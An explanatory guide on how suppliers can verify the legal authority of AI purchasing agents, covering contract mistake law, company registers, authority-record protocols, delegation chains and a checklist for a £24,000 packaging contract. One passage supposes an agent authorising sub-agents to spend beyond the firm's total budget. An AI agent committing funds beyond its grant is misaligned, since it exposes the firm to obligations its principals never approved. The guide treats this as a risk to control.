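For example, a firm has bought £2,000 of packaging a month for years, and its agent confuses a yearly budget with a monthly one and orders £24,000 a month for 12 months, £288,000 in all. The supplier ought to notice the mistake, so the firm could probably disown the order. If the agent had agreed to £2,100 a month when the firm hoped for £2,000, the supplier would have had no reason to suspect a mistake and could hold the firm to the price. The first condition, that the firm could not have foreseen the mistake, may also become harder to meet as agents' mistakes become better known, because a firm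 that has read about prompt injection can't easily claim that its effects were a surprise.

The second condition is difficult to apply when the supplier also uses an agent. UNCITRAL considered a rule on what a party knows in such cases but left the question to judges. Singapore's Court of Appeal had faced the question in 2020, in Quoine v B2C2, after trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. The majority considered what the programmer had known and intended rather than what the software did that day, and refused to set the trades aside for mistake. Article 8 might lead to a different result, because the seller could reasonably be expected to notice such a high price.

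### Checking a company's authority records

These laws help a court to decide a dispute afterwards. Before signing, the supplier needs evidence that someone at the firm with the power to appoint this agent did so. Without that evidence, any analysis of whether a contract exists is "unstable from the start", as Patel writes in *Contracting by Agent*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that software permitted an agent to act, but not whether anyone validly granted it legal authority. The paper proposes a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company.

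Companies House, the UK's public company register, already provides part of the evidence. It names each company's directors, and since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identities. A supplier that deals with the directors in good faith normally doesn't have to check the company's constitution for limits on their powers. But the register doesn't list the employees who may buy packaging or the AI agents they use.

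Verifiable company identifiers can fill some of this gap. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation oversees a system of 20-character codes that identify companies and other organisations. The digital version, the vLEI, lets a company prove with a digital signature that a code belongs to it. The company can also have credentials issued to people in roles such as chief executive or purchasing manager. A supplier can check the chain of signatures from the foundation to an approved issuer, then to the company and the person. But the supplier still can't tell from a job title whether its holder is allowed to spend £24,000 or appoint an AI agent to do so.

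*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would record those limits. The organisation keeps a record of who may act, for what purpose, up to what amount and with how many approvals. Someone named in the record can give an agent a narrower grant, which lists the permitted counterparties, the limits per transaction and in total, the period, whether the agent may delegate further, and when a person must approve.

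When the agent proposes a transaction, ordinary software checks that the record and the grant are still in force. It then reserves the amount, so that two simultaneous deals can't both use the same remaining budget, and issues a single-use credential tied to a hash of that exact transaction. A new payee or a higher value requires a person with independent authority to approve that hash, using a fingerprint or similar check.

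This comes closer to what the supplier needs than a role credential does. But the paper concentrates on payments, where the hash covers details such as the payee and the amount. For a contract, the hash would have to cover every term. The supplier would also depend on whoever first entered the firm's directors and limits in the record. The protocol comes from ChainIT, a company whose products supply most of the parts, so the supplier would need to know how ChainIT checks those entries before relying on them.

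### When one agent appoints another

A purchasing agent might pass the negotiation to a specialist agent run by another company. Human agents generally need their principal's permission, express or implied, to delegate a task that calls for judgement. Blackburn and colleagues include a rule on delegation in each grant. AP2 has no equivalent because version 0.2 leaves delegation between agents out of scope.

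*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that existing tools handle chains of delegation poorly. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, issues a token with a fixed list of permissions. When one agent passes work to another, the system needs several tokens nested inside each other, and none of them adapts to changing circumstances. Ibrahim and Li propose recording each delegation as a link with its own conditions, making each link narrower than the one before, and checking the whole chain whenever an agent acts.

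A supplier applying this rule has to use the lowest value and the shortest term set at any step. If the firm lets its agent sign contracts for up to £25,000 and 12 months, and that agent lets the specialist sign for up to £20,000 and 24 months, the specialist can agree to £20,000 over 12 months at most. A contract for £24,000 fails even though it is within the firm's limit.

Giving each agent a smaller limit than the agent above it doesn't cap the total, however. A purchasing agent with a £25,000 limit could authorise two specialists to spend £15,000 each, or £30,000 together. To prevent this, the firm needs a shared record that reserves money from a single budget, as in Provable Authority. A simpler arrangement is for the specialists to negotiate and the original purchasing agent to sign, so the supplier has only one grant to check.

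### A supply contract worth £24,000

A furniture maker's purchasing agent accepts a supplier's offer of packaging at £2,000 a month for 12 months. The firm's authority record allows the agent to commit up to £25,000 in total, on packaging only, for no more than a year. The supplier should check the following before it signs.

| What to check | Source |
|---|---|
| The firm exists and is still active | Companies House |
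| The key belongs to the firm | A verifiable company identifier, or a key the firm supplied through a separate channel |
| The person who appointed the agent had power to do so | Companies House for a director; the firm's authority record or a board resolution for anyone else |
| The grant covers packaging, £24,000 and 12 months | The grant, signed by that person |
| The grant is still in force, with £24,000 unspent | A live query to the firm's authority record |
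| The agent accepted these terms | A signature over a hash of the whole contract |

The supplier should compare the agent's grant of authority with the whole commitment, not the monthly bill. A £2,500 limit on each payment would cover every invoice but wouldn't show that the agent could commit the firm to all 12. An AP2 mandate for 12 monthly payments isn't enough either, because it allows the agent to pay for packaging but doesn't establish that the firm agreed to keep buying it.

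The headline price can also understate the firm's commitment. If the contract lets the supplier raise the price by 10% each quarter, the firm could pay £6,000, £6,600, £7,260 and £7,986, a total of £27,846, which is over the agent's limit. If the contract renews automatically, missing the notice date commits the firm to a second year. Software can compare the total with the limit, but somebody has to find these clauses first, and a language model may miss one.

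The supplier should insist on a human signatory if any of these applies:

- the possible total or the length exceeds the grant, or the supplier can't work out the total;
- the contract renews automatically, requires the firm to buy only from this supplier, or makes it liable for losses without a cap;
- this is the firm's first order, or the delivery address has just changed;
- the supplier can't reach the authority record, or the agent was appointed by another agent without clear permission;
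- the price or quantity is far from what the firm usually agrees to.

The signatory should be a director or someone named in the firm's record, and should sign the same final text as the agent. The supplier should reach that person through contact details it already has or finds independently, because an attacker who controls the agent could supply a false phone number.

A ten-minute call to check the agent's authority costs about £5 if staff time costs £30 an hour. If the firm disowned the contract after two months, the supplier might already have delivered £4,000 of packaging and be unable to recover the price. The call would be worth making if it prevented such a loss more than once in 800 contracts.

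Withdrawing the agent's authority doesn't end a contract that already binds the firm. Cancelling the payment mandate would stop the £2,000 payments, but the firm would still owe the money. The supplier should therefore keep the signed grant and the answer to its live query, with the time of each. In England, the supplier generally has six years from a breach to sue on an ordinary contract, so it should keep these records for at least seven years from signing. If the agent asks in month eight to double the monthly quantity, the supplier has to check the agent's authority again, because that is a new commitment and the firm may have withdrawn the grant since the original contract.
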